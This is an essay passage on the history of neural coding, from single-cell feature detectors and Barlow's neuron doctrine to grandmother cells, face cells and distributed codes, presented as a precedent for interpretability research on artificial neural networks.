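# Single neurons, grandmother cells and population codes: neuroscience as a precedent for AI interpretability

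## Neurons, codes and activation spaces

Neural coding is the study of how the activity of nerve cells carries information about the world. Neuroscientists have recorded from single cells in living brains since the 1950s, and they have disagreed about how much a single cell can explain. Some hold that each neuron represents something in particular, and that explaining perception means finding out what. The extreme case is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. Others hold that the information lies in the joint activity of many neurons, called a population code, and that one cell alone may mean very little. Researchers in interpretability, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, faced the same choice in the 2010s, and some have borrowed methods and vocabulary from neuroscience.

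### Spikes, receptive fields and tuning curves

A neuron sends signals along its fibre as brief electrical impulses, or spikes. In 1928 the physiologist Edgar Adrian found that these impulses always have the same size. According to the Nobel Prize organisation's page *Edgar Adrian*, a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent and activates more fibres. Much of the signal therefore lies in a cell's firing rate, which is the number of spikes divided by the time over which they are counted.

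In *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) reported that a single fibre from the eye of a horseshoe crab discharged 53 impulses in 1.5 seconds of steady light, or about 35 per second. When a second facet of the eye was also lit, the fibre discharged 43 impulses, or about 29 per second, although the light on its own facet was the same. So even in a very simple eye, a cell's firing rate depends partly on its neighbours' activity.

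Cortical cells are noisier. Their response to the same stimulus varies between presentations, and they fire a little with no stimulus. Researchers usually reduce this noise by smoothing each spike train with a short sliding window and then averaging over repeated trials, as Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) describe in *The geometry of cognition*. The brain can't average over trials this way, because a downstream cell receives only the spikes from the present trial.

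The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the retina where light can change the neuron's firing. Hartline applied the idea to the frog, where one fibre's field covered about a square millimetre and overlapped with many others. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, mapped such fields in the first cortical area that handles vision. One of their cells responded weakly to a small spot of light in the centre of its field. It responded strongly to an upright slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, but not to the same slit laid flat. This was because the upright slit lay along a strip where light excited the cell, while the flat one touched little of that strip and ran across the flanks, where light inhibited the cell.

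To obtain a tuning curve, researchers turn the slit in small steps and plot the cell's average firing rate against the angle. The curve is often bell-shaped, with its peak at the cell's preferred angle. It is written f(θ), the mean response to a stimulus with value θ.

Two facts make it hard to read the peak as the angle the cell stands for. A rate halfway up the bell fits two angles, one on each side of the peak, so one cell's rate is not enough to tell which of them is present. At the peak the curve is flat, so a small turn of the slit hardly changes the rate. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes this using Fisher information, a measure of how well responses separate neighbouring stimuli. For a cell whose spike counts follow Poisson statistics (the variance equals the mean), Fisher information is f′(θ)²/f(θ), the squared slope of the curve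 divided by the rate, which is zero at the peak. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) shows that the stimulus a cell encodes best depends on noise. When the responses of the paper's model cell varied little, the cell carried most information about stimuli 37 degrees to either side of its preferred one. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak, because only a very high rate still stood out from the background.

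### What an artificial neuron computes

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for φ leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With weights 2 and −3, constant 0.2 and inputs 1 and 0.5, the sum and the output are both 0.7. If the second input rises to 1, the sum is −0.8 and the output is zero. Training adjusts the weights.

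Hartline and his colleague Floyd Ratliff used a similar formula for the receptors in the crab's eye. They described each receptor by its own excitation minus a weighted sum of its neighbours' firing rates, counting a neighbour only once its rate passed a threshold. An artificial neuron, however, outputs a number without producing spikes, and a fixed network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input. Researchers can also record every unit in the network, whereas a physiologist samples only a few of a very large number of neurons.

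### Activation space and directions

A recording of n neurons at one moment is a list of n numbers, which is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In artificial networks, this space is called activation space. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* describes it as the set of all possible combinations of neuron activations, where each neuron is an axis and a combination of neurons is a vector. Neuroscientists call the same construction state space, and Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, apply one set of geometrical tools to both biological and artificial networks.

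An example with two neurons shows what the picture adds. Suppose neurons A and B each rest at 20 spikes per second and carry two features of an object, redness and roundness. Here are two ways they could do this, with A's rate first.

| Object | Features along the axes | Features along the diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither red nor round | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Red only | 30, 20 | 30, 30 |
| Round only | 20, 30 | 10, 30 |
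| Red and round | 30, 30 | 20, 40 |

In the middle column, A is a redness cell and B is a roundness cell. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the convenient case for studying an artificial network, because each neuron fires for one feature, such as the colour red, and researchers can examine the neurons one by one.

In the right-hand column, neither cell can be interpreted alone. B speeds up equally for a red cube and a white ball. A speeds up for red things, slows down for round ones, and stays at its resting rate for a red ball. Together, though, the two cells still carry all the information. If a and b are their departures from the resting rate of 20, then (a + b)/2 is 10 when the object is red and 0 when it is not, and (b − a)/2 does the same for roundness. Each formula is a direction, a weighted combination of units, and computing it projects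 the point onto a line through the space. The two lines run along the axes in the first scheme and at 45 degrees to them in the second.

The four points form a square in both schemes, though the second square is rotated and larger. Kriegeskorte and Wei state the general rule that the tuning of the cells determines the geometry of the population's patterns, but that different sets of tuned cells can produce the same geometry. A map of the distances between patterns therefore leaves out what each cell responds to, which a list of tuning curves would show.

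Directions are useful only if features combine in an orderly way, which they sometimes do. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes an artificial network whose vectors for an elephant and for a pink ball add up to roughly its vector for a picture of both. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles. A network can store more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

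### Three codes with ten neurons

How many neurons should take part in representing one thing? Suppose ten neurons, each of them either on or off.

If exactly one of ten neurons is on at a time, there are 10 possible patterns, and the code is local. If exactly three are on, there are (10 × 9 × 8)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 120 patterns, and the code is sparse. If any pattern is allowed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the code is dense, with half the neurons on on average. The gaps widen quickly as the number of neurons grows. A hundred neurons give 100 patterns with one on, about 17 trillion with ten on, and about 10³⁰ with no restriction. The border between sparse and dense is a matter of convention, and Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, note that competing definitions have led to disputes over which codes count as sparse. Foldiak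 and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, allow a local code to use several neurons for an item, as long as none of them serves another item.

Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, rates the three codes like this:

| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items it can represent | very few | many | very many |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
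| Interference | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of faults | none | high | very high |
| Items present at once | unlimited | several | one |

The ten neurons show where most of these ratings come from, and where one of them needs a condition.

Codes differ in how easily a later neuron can read them. Such a neuron can compute a weighted sum of its inputs and compare it with a threshold. It can pick out any group of items from a local code by giving weight 1 to the members and 0 to the rest, but it often cannot do so from a dense code. For example, no choice of weights makes it fire only when exactly one of two neurons is on. If each neuron alone pushes the sum over the threshold, both together push it further over. The task needs another layer of neurons in between. Sparse codes fall in the middle, since a single layer can perform a larger share of such tasks than it can with a dense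 code.

Földiák's "very high" rating for the damage tolerance of dense codes holds only if most of the possible patterns are unused, as he expects they would be in any brain. Földiák and Endres estimate that about 40 neurons could give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern, so a population of millions would have far more patterns than it needs. In the ten-neuron examples, if neuron 4 dies, the local code can no longer represent item 4. In the three-of-ten code, 36 of the 120 patterns include neuron 4, and each of these still has two active neurons. All 120 patterns remain distinct, provided that the receiver can use those with two active neurons instead of three. A second death makes some patterns identical, leaving 92 distinct ones. The dense code that uses all 1,024 patterns does worst, because a single death merges them in pairs and leaves 512. Duplicating cells can also make a local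 code more reliable: if two cells each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99.99 per cent of the time.

When two items are presented together, the local code has two neurons on, and these identify the items unambiguously. In the sparse code, if one item activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the other activates 4, 5 and 6, six neurons are on. Those six contain 20 different triples, so 18 items that nobody presented also seem to be present. Földiák calls these "ghost" items. There are fewer of them if the code uses only a few of its 120 patterns. In the full dense code, the mixture of two patterns is a third pattern with its own meaning.

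Overlap also causes interference in learning. The triples 1-2-3 and 1-2-4 share two neurons, so what a network learns about one item partly carries over to the other. This is useful for a lion and a tiger but dangerous for an edible mushroom and a poisonous one. A local code prevents both kinds of transfer. In *Cortical coding*, Rolls (2016) treats the loss of useful transfer as a major argument against grandmother cells, because their code would not reflect similarities between perceptions at all.

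Whether the carry-over is useful depends on what the neurons stand for, which the counts don't measure. Földiák points out that a code could assign its triples at random, or could give each neuron a meaningful property and represent an item by the combination of its properties. The two codes may be equally sparse, but only the second gives similar items similar patterns. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* describes a related ambiguity in the word "distributed", which can mean either that an item is composed of several features or that the code uses superposition. People who agree that a code is distributed may still disagree about whether its single units mean anything.

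### Selectivity, decodability and use

Arguments about neural codes often run together three questions that call for different experiments.

A unit's selectivity describes which stimuli it responds to, and a tuning curve measures this only for the stimuli the experimenter tried. A cell that fired for one picture in a hundred may also fire for thousands of pictures that nobody showed it, and Földiák warns against taking such a result as proof of extremely narrow tuning. Experimenters can also miss a cell with a very rare preference, because it appears unresponsive and they move on to the next one.

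Decodability is what an observer could work out from the activity of a group of units. It can be high where selectivity is poor, as with the diagonal scheme above. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the example of two cells with wave-shaped tuning curves a quarter-cycle apart. As the stimulus turns, their joint activity traces a circle in activation space, so every angle has its own point, though either cell alone would confuse pairs of angles. But decodability is easy to achieve. Whatever a person can recognise in a photograph must in some sense be present in the light receptors of the eye, or later stages could not extract it, yet nobody would say that the receptors represent faces. A claim that something is decodable therefore needs to specify a decoder, and the usual choice is a single weighted sum, because one neuron could compute it. As *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*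 (2024) notes, the arrangement of activity limits what later networks can read out and transform.

Whether a system uses activity depends on what the system itself does with it. Suppose that in the diagonal scheme only B connects onward. An experimenter with electrodes in both cells can decode redness perfectly, but the rest of the brain receives a signal that mixes redness with roundness. Recording A and B would not reveal this. The experimenter would have to intervene, or at least know the wiring. Hartline found that light on neighbouring facets of a crab's eye slowed a receptor's firing, and that the slowing disappeared when he cut the fibres that run sideways between them. This is evidence that the eye uses the neighbours' activity, and correlations between firing rates could not have provided it. In an artificial network, the equivalent experiment is to set a unit to zero, or push the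 activity along a chosen direction, and see whether the output changes.

Neuroscientists began with the selectivity of single cells and, over half a century, gave increasing weight to what can be decoded from populations. Researchers studying artificial networks moved from neurons to directions in activation space in about ten years. How well the history of neuroscience can guide interpretability depends on whether the two fields changed their unit of explanation for the same reasons, and on how often either has tested whether the brain or network uses the information that can be decoded from it.

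## Feature detectors, Barlow's doctrine and the first grandmother cells, 1953–1984

In the late 1880s the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal began to argue that the nervous system consists of separate cells that touch without fusing. Many anatomists then believed that nerve fibres formed one continuous net. Cajal's view, the neuron doctrine, is a claim about anatomy. Physiologists took much longer to agree on how these cells work, and *The physiological construction of the neurone concept (1891–1952)* (2006) covers their disputes up to the point where they could record from inside single cells.

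In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow borrowed the name "neuron doctrine" for a claim about function. He proposed that what we perceive corresponds to the activity of individual, selectively tuned neurons. This doesn't follow from Cajal's claim that neurons are separate cells. In the diagonal scheme for redness and roundness, the two cells are physically separate, yet neither can be interpreted alone. Barlow therefore needed other evidence, and most of it came from two decades of recordings in frogs, rabbits and cats.

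### The frog's retina

Barlow began studying the frog as a research student in Cambridge because he distrusted Hartline's measurements. Hartline had found receptive fields so large that a frog relying on them should have seen very poorly. Barlow's supervisor, Edgar Adrian, warned him against trying to prove such a clever man wrong, as Barlow recalled in *An Interview with Horace Barlow* (Husbands, 2008).

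He recorded from ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, whose fibres form the optic nerve. He measured how sensitive each cell was to spots of light of different sizes. Sensitivity fell when the spot grew beyond a certain size, even though a larger spot delivers more light, because the light had spread onto a surrounding zone that inhibited the cell. This was the first account of such lateral inhibition in a vertebrate retina.

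Hartline had sorted the frog's cells by whether they fired when a light came on, when it went off, or both. Barlow found in 1953 that the "off" cells add up the dimming across their whole field, while the "on-off" cells compare the centre of the field with its edge. The on-off cells were also very sensitive to movement, and some responded best to a small moving object. Barlow suggested that they could act as fly detectors. He took the idea partly from Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour and thought that simple animals' reactions depend on crude discriminations made early in the sensory pathways.

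Barlow also tried to connect the cells to another behaviour. A frog's left eye makes it turn to follow things moving to the right, but not to the left. If the retina made this selection, the cells of that eye should fire only for rightward movement. They also fired for leftward movement, which the frog did not follow, so he gave up the hypothesis, as he recounts in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (Barlow, 1969).

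Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went much further with the same animal in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They objected to the usual stimulus, a small spot of light, because using it assumed that the eye's job was to report light intensity point by point. They wanted to show the frog things it would eat or flee from, so they placed an aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, in front of its eye and moved small objects over the inner surface with a magnet held outside. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, and later from the fibres' endings in the tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain. Apart from a small group of fibres that measured overall darkness, they found four kinds.

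| Kind of fibre | What makes it fire | Width of field | Speed of conduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast detector | a sharp edge, moving or still | about 2° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Convexity detector | a small, dark object with a curved boundary | larger, for example 7° | 0.2–0.5 m/s |
| Moving-edge detector | any distinct edge, but only while it moves | about 12° | about 2 m/s |
| Dimming detector | a fall in light | about 15° | about 10 m/s |

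The convexity detectors impressed them most. When they moved a dark square, 8 degrees wide, through a fibre's receptive field of about 7 degrees, the fibre fired well if a corner led but not if a straight edge did. It did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. Moving a fly-sized object across the photograph produced an excellent response, which vanished when they fixed the object to the picture and moved the two together. A fibre would keep firing at a small object that had entered its field and stopped, until a tenth of a second of darkness ended the firing permanently.

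This closely matches the frog's habits. A frog will starve among dead insects and will jump at almost anything small that moves. But the link to behaviour rests on this resemblance, because Lettvin and his colleagues did not silence the convexity detectors to see whether the frog stopped hunting. They showed what the fibres respond to, but not how the frog uses their signals. The names they gave the four kinds of fibre also simplify a little, since they reported transitional cases between contrast and convexity detectors. They declined to measure how each response varied with the stimulus, because a moving pattern has too many properties to test one at a time.

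The researchers found that the tectum keeps the four kinds of fibre apart. The fibres lie scrambled in the optic nerve but end in four separate layers. Each layer holds a complete map of the retina, and the four maps line up. When the researchers cut a frog's optic nerve and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to the correct layers. Each spot in the visual field also falls within the overlapping fields of many ganglion cells, so even a single fly makes a group of detectors fire.

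Barlow and Hartline at first believed little of this. Barlow changed his mind about one surprising claim, that some cells prefer one direction of movement, after he and Richard Hill found such cells in rabbits in 1963. In later recordings from a rabbit's ganglion cell, the preferred direction stayed the same when the experimenters changed the background light, and even when they replaced a bright spot with a dark one. The cell had the constancy one would want in a detector of direction.

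### Lines in the cat's cortex

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began studying the cat's visual cortex with the spots of light and dark that worked well on ganglion cells, but the cortical cells hardly reacted. One day in 1958, after hours with a single cell, they slid a glass slide carrying a black dot into their instrument, and the cell fired "like a machine gun" (Hubel, quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). The cell was responding to the slide's edge rather than the dot, because the edge cast a faint line that moved across the retina at the cell's preferred angle.

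The cell Hubel and Wiesel described in 1959, which fired for a vertical slit but not a horizontal one, was what they called a simple cell. An experimenter who has mapped a simple cell's field with flashing spots can predict how it will respond to a bar. In 1962 they described complex cells, whose responses can't be predicted this way. Mollon (1977), in *Neural Analysis*, reproduces an example with a field three degrees across. It responded when a horizontal slit was turned off anywhere in the upper half of the field or turned on anywhere in the lower half. A rectangle of light that filled either half had no effect, although it covered every position in that half where a slit had worked. By 1965 Hubel and Wiesel had also described "hypercomplex" cells, some of which fired for a bar of the right length but not for a longer one.

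Hubel and Wiesel explained this by a hierarchy. A simple cell adds up inputs from a row of cells with small round fields, so only a line along the row excites it strongly. A complex cell adds up inputs from simple cells that respond to the same angle at different positions, so it responds to that angle anywhere in its field. Barlow pointed out in 1969 that addition works like "and" in the simple cell, since all parts of the bar must be present, and like "or" in the complex cell. He and William Levick had proposed a separate mechanism for the rabbit, in which some neurons block a response when the stimulus lacks a required property. The trigger feature, meaning the pattern that fires the cell, then has the form "this or this or this, but not that".

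If the hierarchy builds lines from spots and corners from lines, a few more steps might lead to cells for chairs or people. Hubel and Wiesel cautioned in 1965 that the transformations they had seen went only a short way towards explaining how we perceive everyday shapes. In 1977 Mollon wrote that their classes of cell were still in general use, but that the model those classes had first inspired was no longer tenable.

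### Recoding to save impulses

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, considered three purposes for a sensory relay, a place where one set of neurons passes signals to another. A relay might detect "passwords", stimuli such as a passing fly that call for a particular response. It might let other parts of the brain control which signals get through. Or it might recode messages to remove their redundancy, the idea he discussed most.

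He used the term as engineers do. If messages carry H units of information on average and last a time T, and the channel can carry at most C units per second, the redundancy is

1 − H/(CT)

Redundancy is the share of the channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Barlow assumed that nerve fibres are noiseless, that each one either fires or does not in a given interval, and that only the average number of impulses can change. Under these assumptions, a relay can lower redundancy without losing information only by sending fewer impulses on average. It should represent common inputs with the outputs that use the fewest impulses and keep the outputs that use more for rare inputs.

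In his example, two fibres, A and B, enter a relay, and two others, X and Y, leave it. Both inputs are usually silent, and B seldom fires without A. The frequencies below are invented to show the effect.

| Input | Times in 1,000 intervals | Impulses in | Output | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 900 | 0 | neither | 0 |
| A and B | 60 | 2 | X | 1 |
| A alone | 30 | 1 | Y | 1 |
| B alone | 10 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

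The input uses 160 impulses and the output 110. Each input still has its own output, so a later neuron could recover the input exactly. The recoding also changes what the fibres stand for. Y now fires when exactly one of A and B fires. A physiologist who tested Y with A alone and then with B alone would see it fire both times and wrongly conclude that either input excites it. Barlow's theory therefore gave a reason to expect cells like those Lettvin's group had reported, which respond to complicated patterns and look dull or baffling when tested with simple ones.

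He predicted from it that usual stimuli should produce few impulses, that the code should change when the statistics of the input change, and that output cells should stand for complex features. He also took the argument to an extreme he described as amusing, in which perhaps a very few neurons, or only one, represent everything we experience at a given instant. A skilled writer can evoke a complicated scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, which is at most 4 × log₂ 10,000, or about 53 bits per second. One impulse every tenth of a second, in any one of a million cells, could carry 10 × log₂ 1,000,000, or about 199 bits per second, although each cell would fire only about once a day.

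### The five dogmas of 1972

Barlow ended the title *Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?* with a question mark, and he described his five propositions as speculative but also called them dogmas. Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces their wording. The propositions are of different kinds, and one could reject some and keep the rest.

Barlow's first dogma was that, to understand the nervous system, one should study how cells affect one another rather than larger structures or smaller parts. In a longer version he wrote that it is enough to describe what each cell transmits to others and how it responds to what they transmit. The recordings supported him in that single cells had turned out to do interesting things. One fibre from a frog's eye could distinguish a moving fly from a moving meadow, which few people would have guessed twenty years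 earlier.

This dogma is compatible with population codes, since a description of every cell and connection would include the population. There would be reason to doubt it if neurons influenced one another through something the description leaves out, such as the electrical field around a large group of cells, or if someone could have the complete description and still not understand what the system was doing.

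David Marr, a theorist of vision at MIT, made that second objection in *Vision* (1982). He agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing. But he distinguished how a system's parts behave from what procedure they carry out, and both from what problem the procedure solves and why that is the right problem to solve. He called the last the level of computational theory, and Barlow's first dogma leaves it out. Someone could know every connection in a pocket calculator and still need to know what addition is. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) connects Marr's objection with his impression that the field had stalled. In the 1970s physiologists had made many more measurements of single cells, but no advance comparable to the discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s.

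Marr was right about the dogma, but his objection applies less to Barlow's work as a whole. Barlow opened his 1961 paper by remarking that a wing would mystify anyone who did not know that birds fly. With his theory of redundancy, he tried to explain what sensory relays are for, which is the kind of explanation Marr wanted.

According to the second dogma, the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with the smallest possible number of active neurons. Barlow meant the number of neurons that are active, not the total number of neurons. The visual cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres, and he had argued in 1961 that a larger set of fibres can carry the same information with fewer impulses in total. The evidence was that cells further inward from the eye are harder to excite. A spot of light is enough for many ganglion cells, while a cortical cell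 may need a bar at a particular angle and position, moving in a particular direction.

This dogma would be weakened if the fraction of active cells did not fall from the eye to the higher areas, or if the higher areas lost much of the information from the eye. Barlow himself later doubted part of the reasoning. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he compared the roughly two million fibres of the human optic nerves with about a billion neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. He had once hoped that most of those neurons were almost always silent, which would have kept the capacity of the cortex low. But recordings from unanaesthetised animals later showed higher firing rates, and nobody found convincing signs of a large silent reserve. He concluded that redundancy probably rises in the cortex.

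He still thought that having few active cells helps an animal count events, a benefit separate from saving impulses. An animal that learns must keep count of how often things happen. If a neuron fires for only one event, its activity gives the count directly. In a dense code, every neuron also fires for other events, which contaminate the count. In a simple model that Barlow studied with Tony Gardner-Medwin, reliably counting R different events took about R units, although log₂ R units are enough to give each event its own pattern. For a thousand events, that is about a thousand units compared with ten.

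The third dogma is that experience and development match trigger features to redundant patterns, meaning combinations of stimuli that occur together more often than by chance. Edges are an example, because neighbouring points along an object's outline tend to change together. A cell that responds to lines therefore captures a regularity that a cell for single points would miss. Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported in 1970 that kittens raised among stripes of one orientation grew up with cortical cells tuned mostly to similar orientations, but Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk could not reproduce the effect in 1975. Hubel and Wiesel had also found cells tuned to orientation in very young kittens that had seen almost nothing.

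Barlow allowed for both experience and development, so neither result could refute him. A better test is whether trigger features fit the statistics of the animal's environment. Cells tuned to patterns that were no more common than expected by chance, and of no use to the animal, would be evidence against him.

Barlow's fourth dogma holds that what we perceive corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, reports that Barlow named them "cardinal cells" because a church has more cardinals than popes and cardinals rank lower. Barlow thought one cell could not represent a percept because a percept has too many aspects. A grandmother, for example, is also near or far, smiling or cross, and sitting in a particular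 chair.

Together with the second dogma, this means that Barlow's doctrine describes a sparse code. Each cell has its own meaning, but a percept is a combination of active cells, as a sentence is a combination of words. Barlow did not rule out a cell for "grandmother", but he rejected the idea that such a cell could account for seeing her by itself.

In 1972 the support for this dogma was mostly extrapolation from the lower levels, where cells responded to lines and not to anything like a word. The dogma would fail if each percept involved a large share of the high-level cells, or if most of those cells had no nameable trigger feature even though the group carried the information. Some evidence about human vision already pointed towards groups of cells. After someone looks at a grating of fine stripes for a minute, a slightly coarser grating looks coarser than it is. Mollon explains this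 by supposing that many neurons have overlapping preferences for stripe width and later stages detect the peak of activity among them. The first grating makes the cells tuned to fine stripes less responsive, so the second grating produces a peak further towards the cells tuned to coarse stripes. The cells in this explanation are feature detectors, but the width we see depends on the pattern of activity across the whole set.

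The fifth dogma is that a high firing rate means a high certainty that the trigger feature is present. Barlow had worked this out in 1969 for a cell that detects an increase in light. He started from p, the probability of receiving at least the observed amount of light if there had been no increase. The smaller p is, the more certain the cell should be, so he took −log p as the signal. For example, if a receptor has been absorbing 10 quanta of light on average and now absorbs 13, this is weak evidence of an increase, since chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in five. With an average of 100, chance would produce 130 or more about once in 440 times. The same 30 per cent rise gives a signal of 0.7 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

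Barlow and Levick compared this with ganglion cells in the cat. Like the ideal cells, the real ones had responses that grew more steeply in brighter light, but theirs levelled off at about 100 impulses per second. So rate can behave like certainty when only the amount of light varies. The comparison is less convincing for a cell that prefers upright lines, because a middling rate may mean a faint upright line or a bold one that leans. The dogma would be wrong for such a cell if its rate followed the line's strength or angle even when the line was certainly there.

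### Popes, gnostic units and mothers

The idea that Barlow was trying to avoid is older than the term "grandmother cell". William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), described a single "pontifical" cell that all the other cells influence and to which consciousness attaches. In 1940 Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells. James's cell would have had to carry the whole of experience, whereas a grandmother cell stands for only one thing.

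Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, proposed such cells in earnest in *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967). He called them gnostic units and supposed that they sit in specialised areas of the cortex, each devoted to a category such as faces, hands, emotional expressions, voices or places. He put the area for faces roughly where later researchers found one. Gross traces the theory to three sources. The first was Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, in which selectivity might keep increasing beyond the areas they had studied. The second was Karl Pribram and Mortimer Mishkin's finding that monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain, had trouble telling objects apart by sight. The third was clinical evidence that people with brain damage sometimes lose one kind of recognition, such as recognising faces, and keep others.

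Evidence from patients with brain damage supports the existence of Konorski's areas better than that of his units. If losing a piece of cortex destroys face recognition, that piece is necessary for it. This would be equally true if each face were represented by a pattern of activity across thousands of cells there, with no cell devoted to any one person.

Jerome Lettvin, who had worked on the frog experiments, did not know of Konorski's theory when he made up the story that gave the grandmother cell its name and told it to students at MIT. Gross dates the story to 1967 in his summary and to about 1969 in his main text. Barwich gives 1969, which fits better because the story includes the hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, published that year. In the story, a Russian neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether alive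 or stuffed, seen from in front or upside down, in a photograph or a caricature. He removes them all from Portnoy, who is tormented by thoughts of his own mother, and then moves on to grandmother cells. After the operation, Portnoy remembers the red dress that walked around the house and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes.

The joke contains a fairly exact theory. The mother cells form a local code with thousands of copies, so losing one or two would do no harm. They respond to the same person in very different pictures. The surgeon also removes the cells and sees what is lost, an experiment that nobody had done on the frog. Portnoy still understands what a mother is, but he has lost the idea of his own.

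Later writers used the term less precisely. Barwich notes that they moved between a cell for one particular grandmother and a cell for any grandmother, and did not settle whether it should respond to her voice or the smell of her house as well as her face. She also thinks it was a mistake to equate Konorski's gnostic units with grandmother cells. People arguing about grandmother cells in the 1970s could therefore have been arguing about several different hypotheses. Barlow criticised the idea in 1972 without defining it. Hubel and Wiesel later wrote that they doubted such a cell existed, but added that "we have no good alternative to offer."

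### Hands and faces

Charles Gross reviewed Konorski's book for *Science* in 1968. He, David Bender and Carlos Rocha-Miranda were recording from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, which most vision physiologists did not yet consider visual. In 1969 and 1972 they reported neurons there that responded selectively to hands and faces. Gross later thought that Konorski's predictions, Lettvin's work at the same institution and local talk of grandmother cells had probably prepared them to notice such cells.

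Still, the team found the best-known cell by luck. They had tried their usual patterns of light on it without success. Then one of them waved a hand in front of the screen, and the cell fired vigorously. They spent the next twelve hours cutting shapes out of paper to find out why. When they ranked the shapes by the size of the response, the order matched how much each shape looked to them like the shadow of a monkey's hand. No simple measure, such as area or number of edges, explained the order.

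That long day of testing one neuron rules out many simple explanations, but the cell might still prefer a shape that no one thought to cut out. The label "hand cell" also rests on a human judgement of similarity, whereas Hubel and Wiesel could give a cell's preferred orientation in degrees.

Other laboratories took about ten years to confirm and extend the findings. In 1982, David Perrett, Edmund Rolls and Woodburne Caan reported on 497 cells in a fold of the temporal lobe in three alert monkeys. At least 48 responded selectively to faces, two to ten times as strongly as to gratings, simple shapes or other solid objects. These cells were strongly selective for a category, but much less selective than those Lettvin's surgeon had found, because they responded to faces in general, both human and monkey.

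In 1984 Robert Desimone, Thomas Albright, Gross and Charles Bruce published a survey that dealt with part of the problem of choosing stimuli. They tested inferior temporal cells with simple bars and edges as well as models of flowers, snakes, hands and faces, and tried to isolate what triggered each response. Many of the responsive cells fired for almost everything, and most of the selective ones preferred a certain shape, colour or texture. The survey also confirmed a separate group of face cells, which were not typical of the area. These cells responded only when the features of the face were in the right arrangement, and they kept their preference when the face changed size or position.

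Konorski took the early reports as confirmation of his gnostic units, and for some years face cells were the best evidence for grandmother cells. Gross did not think face cells were grandmother cells, because even the most selective ones usually also fired, more weakly, for a variety of other individuals, and different cells were sensitive to different aspects of a face. He thought that a grandmother was probably represented by a group of such cells, each responding to her to a different degree. On this view, the cells are specialised for faces, and the pattern of activity across them represents whose face it is.

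Gross also offered an explanation for why monkeys have so many face cells and hardly any for fruit or branches, which matter to them too. A monkey has to recognise individuals by their faces, which all have the same parts in the same arrangement, but it doesn't need to tell one banana from another to eat it. If monkeys had needed to recognise individual bananas, he suggested, they would probably have banana cells, which would also work in groups.

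## Distributed, local and sparse codes, 1980–2017

If Charles Gross was right that a group of face cells represents a grandmother, the group must identify her more precisely than any single cell does, because each cell also responds to other people. In 1986, psychologists and computer scientists explained how this could work in models built from simple artificial units, and physiologists proposed another explanation after recording from the motor cortex of monkeys.

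### Coarse coding

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argued for the models in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of a book on parallel distributed processing (PDP), their name for computing with many simple connected units. They defined a distributed representation as one in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. They expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, rather than the whole brain taking part in everything, and described the scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

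Because similar animals have overlapping patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also shifts its output for gorillas towards liking onions. Later learning can correct this. If the network learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the connections from units shared by all apes change back, and those from units specific to chimpanzees still encode the liking.

The chapter considers how accurately 100 units, each either on or off, can represent the position of one dot in a square. A local code divides the square into a 10-by-10 grid and gives each small square its own unit. A dot that moves straight across passes through 10 small squares, so the units can distinguish 10 positions along its path.

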